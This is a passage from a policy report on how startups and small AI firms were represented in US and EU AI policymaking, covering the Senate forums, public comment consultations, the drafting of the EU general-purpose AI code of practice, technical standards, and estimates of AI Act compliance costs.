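| National security, 6 December | 21 | 4 | Anduril, Scale AI, Shield AI, Vannevar Labs |

On this count, which does not treat OpenAI and Anthropic as startups, startups had under 5 percent of the places at the first forum and about 10 percent at the other eight. If the two laboratories are counted as startups, the share falls slightly, from 14 percent to 11 percent. Most of the startup places at the later forums were in two sessions, and some of the companies, such as Anduril and Scale AI, were already far from small.

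Industry's share of the guests fell after the first forum. According to Miller, about 60 percent of guests at that forum came from well-known technology companies. Across the first six forums, industry of every kind supplied 44 of the 108 guests. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who attended the fourth forum, welcomed the greater variety but pointed out that the unbalanced first session was also the most visible.

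Large companies also attended more often than startups. Microsoft had people at four of the nine forums and Google at three, while Hugging Face was the only startup to appear twice. Venture capitalists were comparatively well represented. The second forum, on innovation, had more startup investors than startups, and the investors included Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz, John Doerr of Kleiner Perkins and Steve Case of Revolution. Andreessen Horowitz also sent Martin Casado to the eighth forum.

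### Inside the room

A small company that got into a forum could make itself heard. Several people at the fourth forum told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable amount of airtime, partly because guests could speak more freely than at a hearing. That left less time for the others, as sixteen guests shared two hours, an average of seven and a half minutes each. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, said she ran out of time to talk about discrimination in lending.

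The sixth forum covered who should be liable when a product causes harm, which matters a great deal to startups building on other companies' models. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology said most guests agreed that it should be the company best placed to prevent the harm. Depending on the case, that could be the model's developer or the startup using it. Abridge, which makes software for doctors, was the only startup there. Its chief scientist, Zachary Lipton, asked for rules aimed at particular applications instead of AI in general.

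At the eighth forum, some guests suggested that large laboratories wanted regulation to keep competitors out. According to people who attended, the group quickly dismissed the idea. That is weak evidence against it, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both present and the startup side consisted of two investors and Pindrop, which detects fraudulent voice calls. But the sceptics of regulation had interests too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, noticed that the people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at zero were almost exactly those with money at stake.

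The startups at the ninth forum attended mostly as suppliers. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, recalled that technology companies largely pushed for changes that would make the Pentagon a better customer for their products. Senators learned little from these requests about what a safety rule would cost a small developer.

### The roadmap

In May 2024 the working group published a policy roadmap. The group asked committees to address the "unique challenges faced by startups" and supported a review of federal laws that affect how well companies of all sizes can compete in AI. It also backed the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing and data, and favored letting small businesses spend government-backed loans on software and cloud computing.

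The roadmap's proposals for small firms were mostly for money, computing and advice, with little on how future safety duties should differ by firm size. The whole roadmap was a list of non-binding suggestions to committees. The working group published its guests' written statements but only a one-paragraph summary of each discussion, so outsiders cannot trace any of these proposals to a startup's request.

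### How written comment works

A binding federal rule normally begins when Congress passes a statute giving an agency power over a subject. The agency drafts a rule and, in some cases, shows it to a panel of small businesses first. It then publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and opens a public file called a docket, usually on Regulations.gov. Anyone can submit a written comment or attach a document until the deadline. When the agency issues the final rule, it usually answers the main objections in writing because opponents may challenge the rule in court. Lawyers call this procedure notice-and-comment.

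A request for information comes earlier, and in it the agency publishes questions instead of a draft rule. The agency doesn't have to write a rule afterwards or explain what it did with the answers. Much of the American consultation on AI has taken this form.

A startup can respond to a request for information while officials are still deciding on an approach, but they are free to ignore the replies. Officials must read the comments on a proposed rule, but by then they have settled on an approach, so a comment is more likely to change a definition or a deadline than the basic design.

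### Who writes, and with what evidence

Businesses wrote 709 of the 2,664 comments that Tran and colleagues analysed, more than any other group. For comments of equal length, trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many sources as individual companies did, and universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many.

Companies and their associations differed most in their use of legal sources, which associations cited at over three times the rate of companies. There was no clear difference in their use of research. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which companies argue informally and their associations make the legal case. A startup that cannot pay a lawyer could make a much stronger submission through an association, provided the association's larger members want the same thing.

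The study cannot separate small firms from large ones because the researchers sorted organisations by the government's standard industry codes, which record what a company does but not its size.

The study may also have missed small firms by removing comments shorter than two pages. Individuals wrote 8,327 of the 10,452 short comments, and these could include founders who signed with only a name. The other 2,125 had no label for the type of commenter and were typically about a paragraph long, which is what a startup without policy staff would be likely to send. The number of small commenters missed is unknown but may be large.

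The comments the researchers removed included some from small businesses. Their example of the near-identical letters sent by organised campaigns is from the owner of a small company with clients in the entertainment industry, who accuses OpenAI and Google of threatening small businesses by seeking special treatment under copyright law. Small firms that write to the government about AI do not necessarily want fewer rules for AI developers.

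### Comments and capture

Tran and colleagues found little sign that written comments alone lead to information capture, in which companies gain control of a decision by supplying more technical material than officials can check. They reached this conclusion because business comments contained relatively little evidence. They had also expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, but found no reliable difference between businesses and other commenters. Thirty-eight organisations of several kinds, only ten of them businesses, made 55 percent of all citations to a commenter's own work.

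Counting citations is useful but misses some of what companies know. A laboratory can describe how its unreleased model behaves without citing anything, and officials may find that more valuable than several academic papers. The study also did not measure whether any comment changed a rule. Companies also lobby and testify to Congress, so a large company that submits a thin comment may have made its main case elsewhere.

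Later research found that agencies favour well-resourced commenters. However, Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules found that agencies often cite comments they go on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. He thinks they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. A long official reply to Google may therefore reflect fear of a lawsuit more than agreement with its argument.

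Research on mass comment campaigns finds that large numbers of similar comments have little measurable effect on final rules, so a thousand founders signing the same letter would probably achieve less than one association that submitted good cost figures.

### Three consultations compared

How a government requests comment may also affect who responds. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares an American request for comment on open-weight models with broader consultations on AI policy in Australia and Colombia.

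| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time open | Five weeks, 2024 | Two months, 2023 | Nine days, 2024 |
| Outreach | Official notice, speeches in Washington | Discussion paper, 12 meetings | Website and social media posts |
| Published responses | 326 | 447 | 73 |
| From companies | 30 (9%) | 106 (24%) | 18 (25%), including unions |

The Australian government heard from more than three times as many companies as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) did, despite Australia's much smaller population. Australia also gave companies longer to respond, and held a virtual town hall for 345 people and 11 smaller roundtables. The NTIA asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and many respondents answered only a few. Small companies have to choose which questions to skip because they have fewer staff to share the work than large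 companies do.

Colombia had the highest share of responses from the private sector but the fewest in number, so the percentage means little. Its science ministry did not attach the draft policy to its call for comments, and one respondent had trouble finding the draft. The final version came out six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure as the draft.

Better outreach probably explains only part of Australia's lead. Australia's consultation covered responsible AI in general, which affects almost any business, while the American one covered a narrower technical question. The Australian consultation also coincided with an official report on Robodebt, a scandal over unlawful automated demands for welfare repayments, which may have made Australians more eager to respond. Aaronson and Moreno don't divide companies by size, so the extra Australian companies may not have been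 small.

The low American number is still striking because any restriction on publishing model weights would have directly affected open-weight developers, yet only 30 companies of any kind responded. The agency's report acknowledged the comments but didn't show how they had affected its conclusions. Australia did better, publishing an interim response that linked concerns to planned measures, including a temporary expert group. But Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none of the three governments had really changed policy because of what it heard.

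### The 2025 AI Action Plan

The largest American consultation on AI came under Donald Trump. On 6 February 2025 the White House science office asked what a national AI Action Plan should include and gave the public until 15 March to answer. The White House (2025) listed academics, industry groups, companies and state, local and tribal governments among the respondents it had sought. It published 10,068 responses.

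The Institute for Progress, a think tank, found in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) that about 93 percent of responses came from individuals. Most of these were very short and hostile to AI, and around 95 percent concerned copyright. The institute found 721 responses from organisations. It helpfully separated frontier developers from other AI companies, but the second group still includes companies of very different sizes.

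For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort the same responses. They counted 16 from "Big Tech" and 249, about 2.5 percent of the total, from "Small Tech". Even this figure overstates the number from startups, because Small Tech included venture capital firms and every technology company outside a list of 16. The five Small Tech companies whose responses the researchers read closely were Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, ServiceNow, Snowflake and Workday, all large, publicly traded companies.

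The share also depends on the denominator. It would be about a third if 249 were measured against the institute's 721 organisations, although the two analyses sorted responses differently. Officials who set aside the thousands of short letters would have found technology companies outside the top tier well represented. It is unknown how many of those companies were startups, and some founders may have written as individuals.

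Investors made the most prominent arguments on startups' behalf. The venture capital firm True Ventures called mandatory assessments of an algorithm's effects a "gut punch to startups". The General Catalyst Institute, linked to another investor, argued that startups could not afford to follow many states' rules and asked for preemption, meaning a federal law that displaces state laws on the same subject. OpenAI, Google and Meta also wanted preemption. Carvão and colleagues found that the large companies disagreed more sharply over open-weight models, which Meta wanted to export freely and Anthropic wanted to restrict when they were powerful enough.

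The AI companies outside the frontier group had somewhat different priorities from the investors. The Institute for Progress found that they tended to concentrate on government purchasing and AI's effects on markets, while the frontier developers focused more on infrastructure, deregulation and policy abroad. Government contracts may be worth more to young companies than exemptions from future rules.

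The final plan, published in July 2025, did include help for startups. The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* lists a proposal to develop a financial market for computing and improve startups' access to it. The plan also supported open-weight models, which the White House presented as good for smaller businesses, according to *AI in every home* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

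The comments were probably not responsible. Trump's executive order had set the plan's purpose before anyone wrote in, and NITRD, the federal programme that helped run the consultation, described that purpose as strengthening American dominance in AI and sparing companies unnecessary burdens. Many respondents asked for public computing for startups and universities, but the Senate working group had backed the same idea a year earlier.

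## Drafting the European code of practice and technical standards

The European Union let outsiders respond to successive drafts of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, whereas American agencies collected comments and then wrote their policies alone. The code, which is voluntary, came out on 10 July 2025. Companies of any size could apply to take part if they had business in the EU. Companies that develop general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the experts writing the code, but startups that only build on those models did not.

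### What a signature is worth

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those that could do serious harm across society, must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

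The code turns these duties into detailed steps. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few that develop the most advanced ones.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that companies that refuse will have more work to do. For companies that follow the code, the Commission focuses on checking that they do. Others must show that they comply in other ways, such as by analysing the gaps between their own measures and the code's. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models.

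So the code is the benchmark even for companies that reject it. Meta, which refused to sign, already employs people who can write a gap analysis. A small developer may not, which gives it a stronger reason to sign whatever text the drafters produce. But signing does not fully protect a company, because the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

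### An open call in August

The AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising general-purpose AI, accepted applications from 30 July to 25 August 2024. Firms had less than four weeks to apply, at a time when much of Europe is on holiday.

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set fairly mild conditions for taking part. Every organisation had to be in the EU's Transparency Register, a public list of lobbyists. Model developers and startups building on their models had to show existing or planned business in the EU, and for a startup a commercial agreement there could be enough. A startup also had to document its interest in the code, although the AI Office accepted that using a general-purpose model gave it one. Meetings took place online, and the call set no minimum size for organisations. The AI Office did not pay participants or chairs.

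A startup with no contacts in government had a much better chance of taking part in drafting the code of practice than of getting into the Bletchley summit or Schumer's forums. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

Participants could join any of four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, risk mitigation, and companies' internal governance. Independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the drafts, starting from almost 430 submissions to a separate public consultation. After each draft, participants could comment in a meeting or send written comments within two weeks.

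The first draft of the code came out in November 2024. The second followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A founder who wanted to influence the second draft had to study it over Christmas, before the working groups met in the week of 13 January. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the process as inclusive but found its speed and the technical knowledge it required to be barriers.

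### The workshops for model developers

The strongest criticism came from two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which interviewed insiders and obtained lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes a process with two levels of access. Model developers were invited to workshops with the chairs, and 15 American companies made up nearly half of the reported guest list. About 350 other organisations, including representatives of small firms, could not attend.

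Those organisations had much less chance to speak. In the larger meetings, they submitted questions through an online tool and voted for their favourites, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. They could not unmute themselves or use a chat. The AI Office had promised everyone minutes of the developers' workshops, but sources told the campaigners that participants never received them.

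The timing also favoured developers. Their first workshop was on 23 October 2024, and the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) gave the week of 4 November as the expected date for sharing the first draft. Developers could therefore discuss the content with the chairs before there was a draft for others to react to.

The campaigners compared lobbying papers with later drafts to show that access led to influence. Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to ask that large-scale illegal discrimination be moved from the list of risks that developers must assess to an optional list. The third draft included that change. It also replaced a duty to check outside datasets for copyright problems with a duty to make reasonable efforts to obtain information about them.

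Another complaint was about the end of the process, when the chairs were finishing the text in private. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote that a few leading American companies had been given bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission, which gives the claim some weight, but the article doesn't name the companies or date the meetings.

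The campaigners also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office. One of them, Wavestone, had won a partner award from Microsoft, and the think tank CEPS had several large technology companies as paying members. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the campaigners planned to complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The consultants mostly organised meetings and handled questions, but insiders said they also reviewed or summarised written comments. A slanted summary could do real damage, though the campaigners don't give an example of one.

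This is good evidence of unequal access. The Commission announced the workshops itself, so the main fact isn't in dispute. The evidence of influence is better than usual in this field because it includes specific requests and matching changes. It still falls short of the standard Carpenter and Moss set for proving capture, since the companies were not the only source of pressure. The Commission wanted lighter rules to help European businesses compete, and the American government had also objected to the code.

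### What small firms lost

The campaigners wrote mainly on behalf of civil society, and their argument only partly applies to small companies. Weaker copyright duties in the code help Mistral as well as Google, so here small model developers could free-ride on the large companies' lobbying, as Olson would have expected.

Startups that build on other companies' models had more to lose. Civil society groups protested that the third draft would make the firms using a model solely responsible for assessing some risks, as large technology companies had long wanted. These startups also depend on the documentation that model developers must give them, but they were not in the workshops where developers discussed it.

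ACT | The App Association, a trade group for app developers, complained after the third draft that small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) were still being "sidelined in practice". EU law defines SMEs as firms with fewer than 250 staff that also meet a limit on either turnover or balance sheet. The group is an imperfect source on the exclusion of small firms because it has received much of its funding from Apple, which was invited to the workshops.

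Startups and campaigners might not have made good allies anyway. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 submissions to a 2020 consultation, held before the Commission proposed the AI Act. All types of organisation supported some regulation, but businesses were less worried about AI and wanted laxer rules. The difference was larger in countries with stronger AI industries. But comparing businesses with everyone else can't show how startups differed from large companies.

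### Whether developers deserved their own workshops

The Commission justified the workshops by pointing out that the code is mainly addressed to developers. The AI Act lets the AI Office invite all developers to help write the code, and gives civil society and other companies a supporting role.

There is a sound practical argument for involving developers in the drafting. The final code suggests, for example, that evaluators should have at least 20 business days for most tests of a dangerous capability. People who run such tests know whether that is long enough and whether it would delay a release needlessly. Rules offer no protection if nobody can follow them, and a voluntary code is of little use if every developer refuses to sign it. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed developers, which was true by headcount.

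But this argument justifies consulting developers only on what they know. Google has no special expertise on whether mass discrimination is serious enough to belong on a mandatory list of harms. The need for technical advice also doesn't explain why other participants couldn't read the minutes, or why a few companies saw a late draft that others had not.

Because the code was voluntary, large developers could also gain leverage by threatening not to sign. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, five months before the text was final. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some officials had come to judge the code by how many big American companies signed, which let those companies bargain over their signatures. The same threat from Pleias, a small French developer, would have worried few officials in Brussels.

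Whether a measure is practical also depends on a company's size. Microsoft can tell the chairs whether a security measure works, but not whether a company with 40 employees could afford it. The argument for consulting developers therefore also supports including small ones.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the other signatories

The reported guest list for the workshops included Mistral, Hugging Face and the Finnish company Silo AI. The campaigners do not mention the German developer Aleph Alpha, but it may also have been on the list, since they name only 11 of the 30 or so companies invited.

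Being small is less of a handicap for a company that its government regards as a national champion. Aleph Alpha already had political access. In a statement published by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a LobbyControl campaigner said that the German government had "willingly opened its doors" to the company during the AI Act negotiations, and that this had weakened the rules. Cédric O was lobbying for Mistral in the same period, so two of Europe's best-known AI startups had political connections that many much larger companies lacked.

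Both companies were among the code's first 26 signatories, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names, plus xAI, which had accepted only the safety chapter. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but the list does not show why the number fell.

| Type of signatory | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Large or long-established companies | 6 | Amazon, Fastweb, Google, IBM, Microsoft, ServiceNow |
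| Leading laboratories | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Smaller developers | 13 | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias, WRITER |

Smaller developers are a clear majority of the full signatories. This is some evidence that they find the code bearable, or at least prefer it to proving compliance on their own. It is weak evidence of who shaped the text, since a company could sign without having attended any meetings. Appearing on an official list next to Google may also be useful publicity for a little-known firm.

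### What the code relaxes

The AI Act calls for simpler compliance for SMEs, and the drafters adopted this as a principle from the first draft, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Small firms therefore did not have to win it during drafting. The final safety chapter extends the relief to "small mid-caps", companies somewhat above the SME limits.

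| Subject | Other signatories | SMEs and small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the AI Office on each model | Full detail | Less detail where size and capacity make this necessary |
| Oversight of risk by the board | A committee or independent body | Mainly one board member, if the company prefers |
| Checks on the company's own risk management | Internal audit or an equivalent | Periodic review by the board |
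| Independent testers | Required, with some exceptions | The same, but the AI Office may help |

The lighter governance requirements help small companies, because a company with 30 employees has no internal audit department. But small companies must still do the most expensive work, which is to assess every systemic risk before release, run state-of-the-art tests and secure their models against theft. They may ask the AI Office for support with outside testing, but it can refuse.

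Few SMEs will use these provisions, because the duties normally apply only to models above the 10^25 threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below it that has equivalent capabilities or impact. Those SMEs that do use the provisions may be rich, since a laboratory with 200 employees, few sales and a billion euros in the bank can still qualify as an SME. In the copyright chapter, which applies much more widely, some measures are to be proportionate to the developer's size (artificialintelligenceact.eu), but the chapter does not specify what a small developer may skip.

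Two exceptions that don't depend on company size may matter more. Under one, a model is exempt from the security commitments if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This spares many developers behind the frontier the cost of protecting a model from theft when a more capable one is available for free.

The other exception covers a model that is no riskier than an existing "safe reference model". Its developer can skip some requirements, including independent testing before release. But to use a reference model, a developer needs detailed knowledge of how it works, including access to its parameters. Companies automatically meet this condition for their own models, and models released before the code's publication can serve as references. So OpenAI can compare a new model with one of its older ones, while a newcomer has no older model and can't use OpenAI's.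 Samwald and colleagues may have had good safety reasons for this condition, since comparing a model with a rival's secret one would be guesswork, but the exception still helps established developers more than new ones.

### Who interprets the code now

Much of the code's wording is open to interpretation, such as "appropriate" monitoring and "adequate" access for testers. Signatories discuss what such terms mean in practice in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. Most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce*, and they can comment on official guidance before the AI Office adopts it. Given the list of signatories, small developers probably make up a good share of the members, though unlike Google, Pleias probably can't send a specialist to each discussion.

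CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered how developers should use information about a model's behaviour after release. This question has commercial consequences for open-weight developers, which usually have no usage logs to study. The code lets developers use other methods, such as watching public forums or collecting reports from users, but open-weight developers would struggle to comply if the AI Office came to expect logs.

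Startups that only build on other companies' models have no seat on the Taskforce, which may ask outsiders for their views but doesn't have to. Signatories will also have an advantage in revisions of the code, because the AI Office will review it at least every two years and share any update with them for consideration.

Changing a single provision of the code between reviews may be impossible. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code excuses some developers from recording energy use that the AI Act requires them to record. The Commission replied that it could only judge the code as a whole. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked for a meeting by 20 March 2026, according to its *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. If the Commission is right, a company that missed the drafting has to wait for the next review.

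The duties on general-purpose models began to apply a year before the Commission could enforce them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's powers to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls. Until then, a developer that fell behind on the code mainly risked difficult discussions with the AI Office.

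### Getting onto a standards committee

The code is a stopgap until Europe has technical standards for general-purpose models, which are expected in August 2027 or later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Standards for AI products are further along. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC created a joint committee, JTC 21, in 2021, and the Commission asked for standards on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These standards will affect many startups that never train a general-purpose model.

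A startup that wants to take part in JTC 21 has to go through its national standards body, because CEN and CENELEC consist of national bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, that each send delegates and experts to the committee. The startup has to join its national body's AI committee, persuade the other members, and then hope that its country's position prevails in Europe. Countries vote on the finished standard, and larger ones have more votes. A multinational can put employees on several national committees and make the same argument in each, which a startup with one office can't do.

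The fees depend on the country. DIN charges companies for a seat on a committee, while Britain's BSI, which is still a member of CEN, does not. The time required is normally a bigger burden than the fees. In a company of ten, one engineer's day a week on standards is 2 percent of staff time, and the work lasts for years. The Commission originally wanted the high-risk standards by April 2025, and the committee missed that date by a wide margin.

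In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up work on the standards. They gave the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts and allowed a standard to be published without the usual final vote if it passed an earlier one. These changes should save small firms some meetings, but they also remove a chance to object, and experts with time for an intensive drafting group are more likely to work for large employers.

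In January 2025, the campaigners who criticised the code's workshops also counted JTC 21's members. Of about 140, a little over half came from companies or consultancies and fewer than a tenth from civil society. The figures show a strong business presence, but not which businesses are represented. A consultant, for instance, may own a tiny firm but work mainly for very large clients.

To correct the imbalance, the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation requires national standards bodies to encourage SMEs to take part, for example by lowering fees and giving them free access to drafts. The EU and the countries of the European Free Trade Association also fund Small Business Standards, an association that sends experts to technical committees on behalf of small firms. It can comment on drafts but has no vote. Its experts must also represent small businesses of every kind, and those that sell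 AI may want quite different standards from those that buy it.

### Why the standard can matter more than the law

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which is too vague for a startup selling recruitment software to act on. The startup needs to know which errors to measure, on whose data, how often to repeat the test and what records to keep. Technical standards specify these details, which largely determine the cost of compliance.

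Standards are voluntary, but companies have a strong incentive to follow them. Once the EU has accepted that a standard matches the law, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume it complies unless they find evidence otherwise. The code of practice offers no such presumption. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to prove that its own method is just as good, and for a startup, the lawyers and testers could cost more than following the standard. Customers may also require the standard in their contracts.

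A good standard can help a small firm, because a clear checklist is cheaper than an expert opinion on what "appropriate" means. But a standard can do more harm than a strict law if it describes the way large companies already work, with separate teams for development, testing and risk. A company of ten then has to reorganise itself, while Microsoft has little to change. This can happen without anyone on the committee intending it, because engineers tend to write down what they know, and most of the engineers with time to attend know how large organisations work.

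## What compliance costs a small firm: the EU AI Act and the GDPR

Two figures dominate arguments about the AI Act's cost to small companies: €400,000 for a single product and an extra 17 percent on the cost of an AI system. Both go back to a study that consultants finished in April 2021, three years before the Act became law. Each figure holds only under conditions that people quoting it tend to leave out.

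### Where the figures come from

In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written for the European Commission, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues considered a hypothetical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks that five proposed requirements would create, estimated how many minutes each task would take, and priced staff time at €32 an hour. They then added the cost of purchases and extra staff.

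| Requirement | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

Human oversight, for example, costs €864 for staff time, €500 for software and €6,400 for a tenth of a data scientist's salary. The total for all the requirements is 17 percent of €170,000.

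The percentage depends on how much the system costs. The same tasks would add only 3 percent to the cost of a €1 million system. The calculation also compares a yearly expense with a one-off one. Careful companies do some of this work anyway, such as testing for accuracy. Renda and colleagues expected existing practice and experience to cut the cost by about 36 percent by 2025, which would leave roughly €18,700, or 11 percent.

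Other assumptions make the estimate too low. Most experts at a workshop for the study thought €32 an hour did not reflect what AI specialists earn. Doubling the rate would raise the total to about €40,000, or 24 percent. Renda and colleagues also left out the cost of lawyers and consultants, whom small firms hire more often because they have no in-house experts.

The cost estimates that made headlines came from the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, predicted that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent.

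The €31 billion figure can be reproduced from the 2021 study. Its faster growth scenario has AI investment in the EU totalling about €182 billion between 2021 and 2025, and 17 percent of that is €31 billion. But this calculation assumes that every AI system is high-risk and that no company already does any of what the rules require. CEPS, the think tank that led the study, objected to both assumptions in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). It expected the main duties to cover only about 10 percent of systems. On that assumption, and allowing for existing practice, the study's projections for the same five years give a cost of about €2.4 billion, plus €2 billion for checking that products comply.

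CEPS's objection to the €400,000 figure was less convincing. Mueller's press release *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* gave this as the most that a typical small or medium-sized company deploying a high-risk system would pay. CEPS replied that its figures were €193,000 to €330,000 at the start and €71,400 a year afterwards, and guessed that Mueller had simply added €330,000 and €71,400. But the study also added the initial and annual costs, giving a first-year total of €264,400 to €401,450 for a company of 100 people.

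So Mueller had quoted a real number, but it was the top of the range for a company with no quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for how a company designs, tests and maintains its products. The Act requires these procedures from providers, the companies that develop a high-risk AI system or sell it under their own name, but not from companies that only use one.

In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller defended counting the cost of a quality system. Commission staff said they had left this cost out because most companies making AI systems already had such a system. That may be true of medical device makers but is much less likely to be true of a young company selling recruitment software. Renda and colleagues themselves thought SMEs were less likely to have a quality system.

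Both figures are still cited. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) repeat them as upper limits without explaining which company would pay that much. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (Haataja and Bryson) is more useful because it criticises both the Commission's analysis and Mueller's.

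### One product, 50 employees

The €400,000 figure is based on numbers from Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who described a company of 100 people bringing one medical device to market. To adapt his numbers to smaller companies, Renda and colleagues assumed that half of most set-up and audit costs were fixed and half rose with the number of staff. They kept the yearly audit and one full-time compliance employee the same for every company.

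Applied to a provider with 50 employees and one high-risk product, their method gives these first-year costs, in thousands of euros:

| Item | No quality system | Existing quality system |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up or upgrading the system, with training | 61–121 | 5 |
| Outside audit of the system | 24–49 | 24–49 |
| Information security system and its audit | 47 | 47 |
| Documents and outside review of the product | 12–31 | 12–31 |
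| Yearly audit | 9 | 9 |
| One compliance employee | 62 | 62 |
| Total, before rounding | 216–319 | 159–202 |

The figures in the last column are probably too high. Renda and colleagues write that a company with a quality system already has someone maintaining it, yet they still count that person's full salary as a cost of the Act. Without that salary, the total falls to between €97,000 and €140,000.

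The calculation also assumes that an outside body assesses the company. The final Act doesn't require this for most high-risk software sold on its own, such as a program that ranks job applicants, whose provider may assess it internally. Outside assessment mainly concerns some biometric systems and products, such as many medical devices, that already needed it. Removing the outside audits and reviews gives four possible totals for the same company:

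| | No quality system | Existing system and compliance employee |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | €216,000–319,000 | €97,000–140,000 |
| Internal assessment | €156,000–231,000 | €37,000–52,000 |

A company that already has a quality system and someone running it saves between €119,000 and €179,000, which is more than internal assessment saves. After the first year, the compliance employee's salary matters most. Over five years it comes to €312,000, more than all the other items combined. The estimate depends heavily on whether a 50-person company needs a full-time compliance employee for one product. If an engineer can do the work in one day a week, the cost is far lower.

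The yearly €29,277 for the five requirements comes on top of these totals, although the two calculations probably count some of the documents twice.

By the same method, a company of ten people with no quality system and an outside assessment would pay between €177,000 and €252,000. That is more than six times as much per employee as a company of 100 would pay. Renda and colleagues chose the fixed share themselves, so the ratio illustrates how fixed costs hurt small firms but isn't evidence that they do.

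Cobbaert's figures are one expert's informed guess about another industry. Six of the 11 people who gave written feedback at the workshop considered them the most realistic estimates. Actual prices are starting to appear. BSI (2025), which assesses products and quality systems, charges €545 an hour for extra work on changing a certificate, whereas Renda and colleagues assumed €400 an hour for reviewing a product's documents. Using the higher rate for that review would add only about €2,000 to the 50-person company's bill. An error in the salary or the set-up cost would change the total much more.

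### Which startups have to pay

Most startups will not face these costs. The high-risk category covers specific uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, decisions about access to education, and safety functions in products such as lifts. Software that searches contracts for a company's lawyers would normally fall outside it. The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to be high-risk. *AI Act*, published by Ireland's Department of Enterprise, cites the Commission's conclusion that the Act would not affect most SMEs.

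The average doesn't reflect the burden on a startup that sells only recruitment software. A large company can spread the cost of its quality system over many products, or drop the regulated one. Some of the people Renda and colleagues interviewed said they might avoid regulated products. That would lower the Act's measured cost, because a product that nobody builds has no compliance costs, but it would leave hospitals and employers with fewer suppliers.

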